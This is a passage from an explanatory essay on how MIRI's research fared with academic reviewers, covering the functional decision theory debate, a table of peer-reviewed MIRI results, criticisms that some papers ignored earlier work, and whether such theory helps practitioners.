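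The two sides partly disagreed about what a decision theory is for. MIRI wanted to know how to design a successful agent, and a designer should care about how often the agent will face blackmail. Schwarz asked what a person should do in a given situation. He also thought a designer could get many of the same benefits from an agent that used CDT but had different preferences. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

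Other academics had similar doubts. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* as a quick attempt to understand why people around LessWrong disagreed with academic decision theorists. He came to largely negative conclusions about the theory, though he presented the critique as a sign of respect.

#### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the subject, accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", another paper defending FDT, which Soares wrote with the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein. The title refers to an old puzzle in which Death plans to meet a man tomorrow and has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo. Under CDT the man cannot settle on a plan, because once he decides to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that he should stay in Damascus. FDT treats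 Death's prediction as depending on the man's decision, so he can expect to meet Death whichever city he chooses and has no reason to pay for the journey.

This paper began with a puzzle that philosophers already discussed, and it had an author who knew their literature. Its acceptance is good evidence that academic philosophy was open to the idea. Schwarz also denied that the journal had rejected the earlier paper because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. He thought it could have been published after more revisions. As he noted, leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions, so a single rejection doesn't prove much. The earlier paper remained available online, and Schwarz still cited it as a preprint in a later post, published no later than April 2023.

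### Which results reached a refereed venue

Several of MIRI's other central results also passed some form of peer review.

| Result | Venue | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Model polymorphism, a way for agents to trust their successors | Conference on Artificial General Intelligence | 2014 |
| Proof-producing reflection | Interactive Theorem Proving | 2015 |
| Reflective oracles | Logic, Rationality, and Interaction | 2015 |
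| A solution to the grain of truth problem | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence | 2016 |
| The Benford test | Conference on Artificial General Intelligence | 2016 |
| Logical induction, in a short version | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge | 2017 |
| Cooperation between programs with limited time | *Journal of Symbolic Logic* | 2019 |
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | *Journal of Philosophy* | 2020 |

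A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It avoids paradox by answering some questions at random. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used it to solve the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of agents that can all learn to predict one another.

Conferences were usually faster than journals. The short paper on logical induction appeared less than a year after the long one, while Critch's article on program cooperation and "Cheating Death in Damascus" each took about three years from first circulation. Some venues were also harder to satisfy than others. The conferences on artificial general intelligence attract people who already take the subject seriously, so acceptance there is weaker evidence of how other computer scientists regarded the work.

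Much of the research never went through peer review, or had not by September 2016, when Soares listed MIRI's papers. He listed "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence" and an earlier decision theory paper as preprints, and "Optimal Predictors" as an unpublished draft. The 2012 paper on the reflection principle seems to have remained a draft, and "Embedded Agency" came out as a forum series and a preprint. The results that did best with referees usually answered a question that some specialists already recognised, such as how to build a proof checker or whether two programs can cooperate.

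### The charge of ignoring earlier work

A researcher once paid by MIRI wrote in a comment on Wentworth's postmortem that the institute had made important progress but missed the chance to do much more. The researcher blamed an echo chamber, poor organisation and a "not invented here" attitude, and thought MIRI had used too little learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. The researcher had mostly not felt comfortable writing about this while on MIRI's payroll, although MIRI never discouraged it. That reluctance matters because many of the people qualified to review papers in this small field depend on the same few employers and donors.

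The researcher cited Open Philanthropy's reviews as evidence. One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" listed nine relevant works, some of which the paper had missed. "Asymptotic Convergence" also misdescribed an earlier result as requiring limits on delays, and used unclear new notation where a standard framework would have been enough. Soares conceded that the notation was stranger than necessary, explaining that "we aren't natives to this subfield". A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" would have asked for a comparison with work from the 1960s on learning a language from examples. Schwarz's remarks about Gauthier and Fisher show that the problem extended beyond computer science.

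Some of the work clearly did engage with earlier research. The outside reviewer of the reflection paper thought it built properly on the most relevant research, and noted that one of its authors had done some of that research. Barasz and colleagues discussed economists' earlier work on programs that read each other's code. Even the reviewer who found citations missing from "Asymptotic Convergence" thought its authors knew the literature, and the other outside reviewer considered the problem so new that there was little to build on.

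The charge therefore fits some papers much better than others. Kumar was a major contributor to HOL and Levinstein was an academic philosopher, and the papers they helped write did well with specialists. Before a referee sees the draft, a co-author from the relevant discipline can supply what a supervisor would have taught. MIRI's early workshops were a good way to meet such people, but MIRI increasingly filled its later ones with its own staff.

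### Theory that practitioners can use

Some reviewers doubted that the research would ever help anyone build a safe system, and better citations would not have satisfied them. In his March 2026 talk, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah argued that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how developers train and use modern AI. He thought theory was most useful when it dealt with something practitioners cared about, made predictions they could test, offered concrete solutions, and accounted for computing requirements and the difficulty of implementation.

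Most of the papers in the 2016 review would fail on several of these points. An adviser who read "Inductive Coherence" made a similar criticism at the time, and wanted more safety research like the work on Q-learning, a method by which an AI system learns to estimate how good its options are. Researchers had found that these estimates were systematically too high, and a modified version of the method corrected the bias and worked better in practice.

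Soares agreed that it was worth doing, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He thought a small institute could contribute more by studying questions those researchers were likely to neglect. This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it means few practitioners will be looking for the results. A theorist who takes Soares's advice and wants to influence practice will need someone like Shah to explain which parts of the theory an engineer could test.
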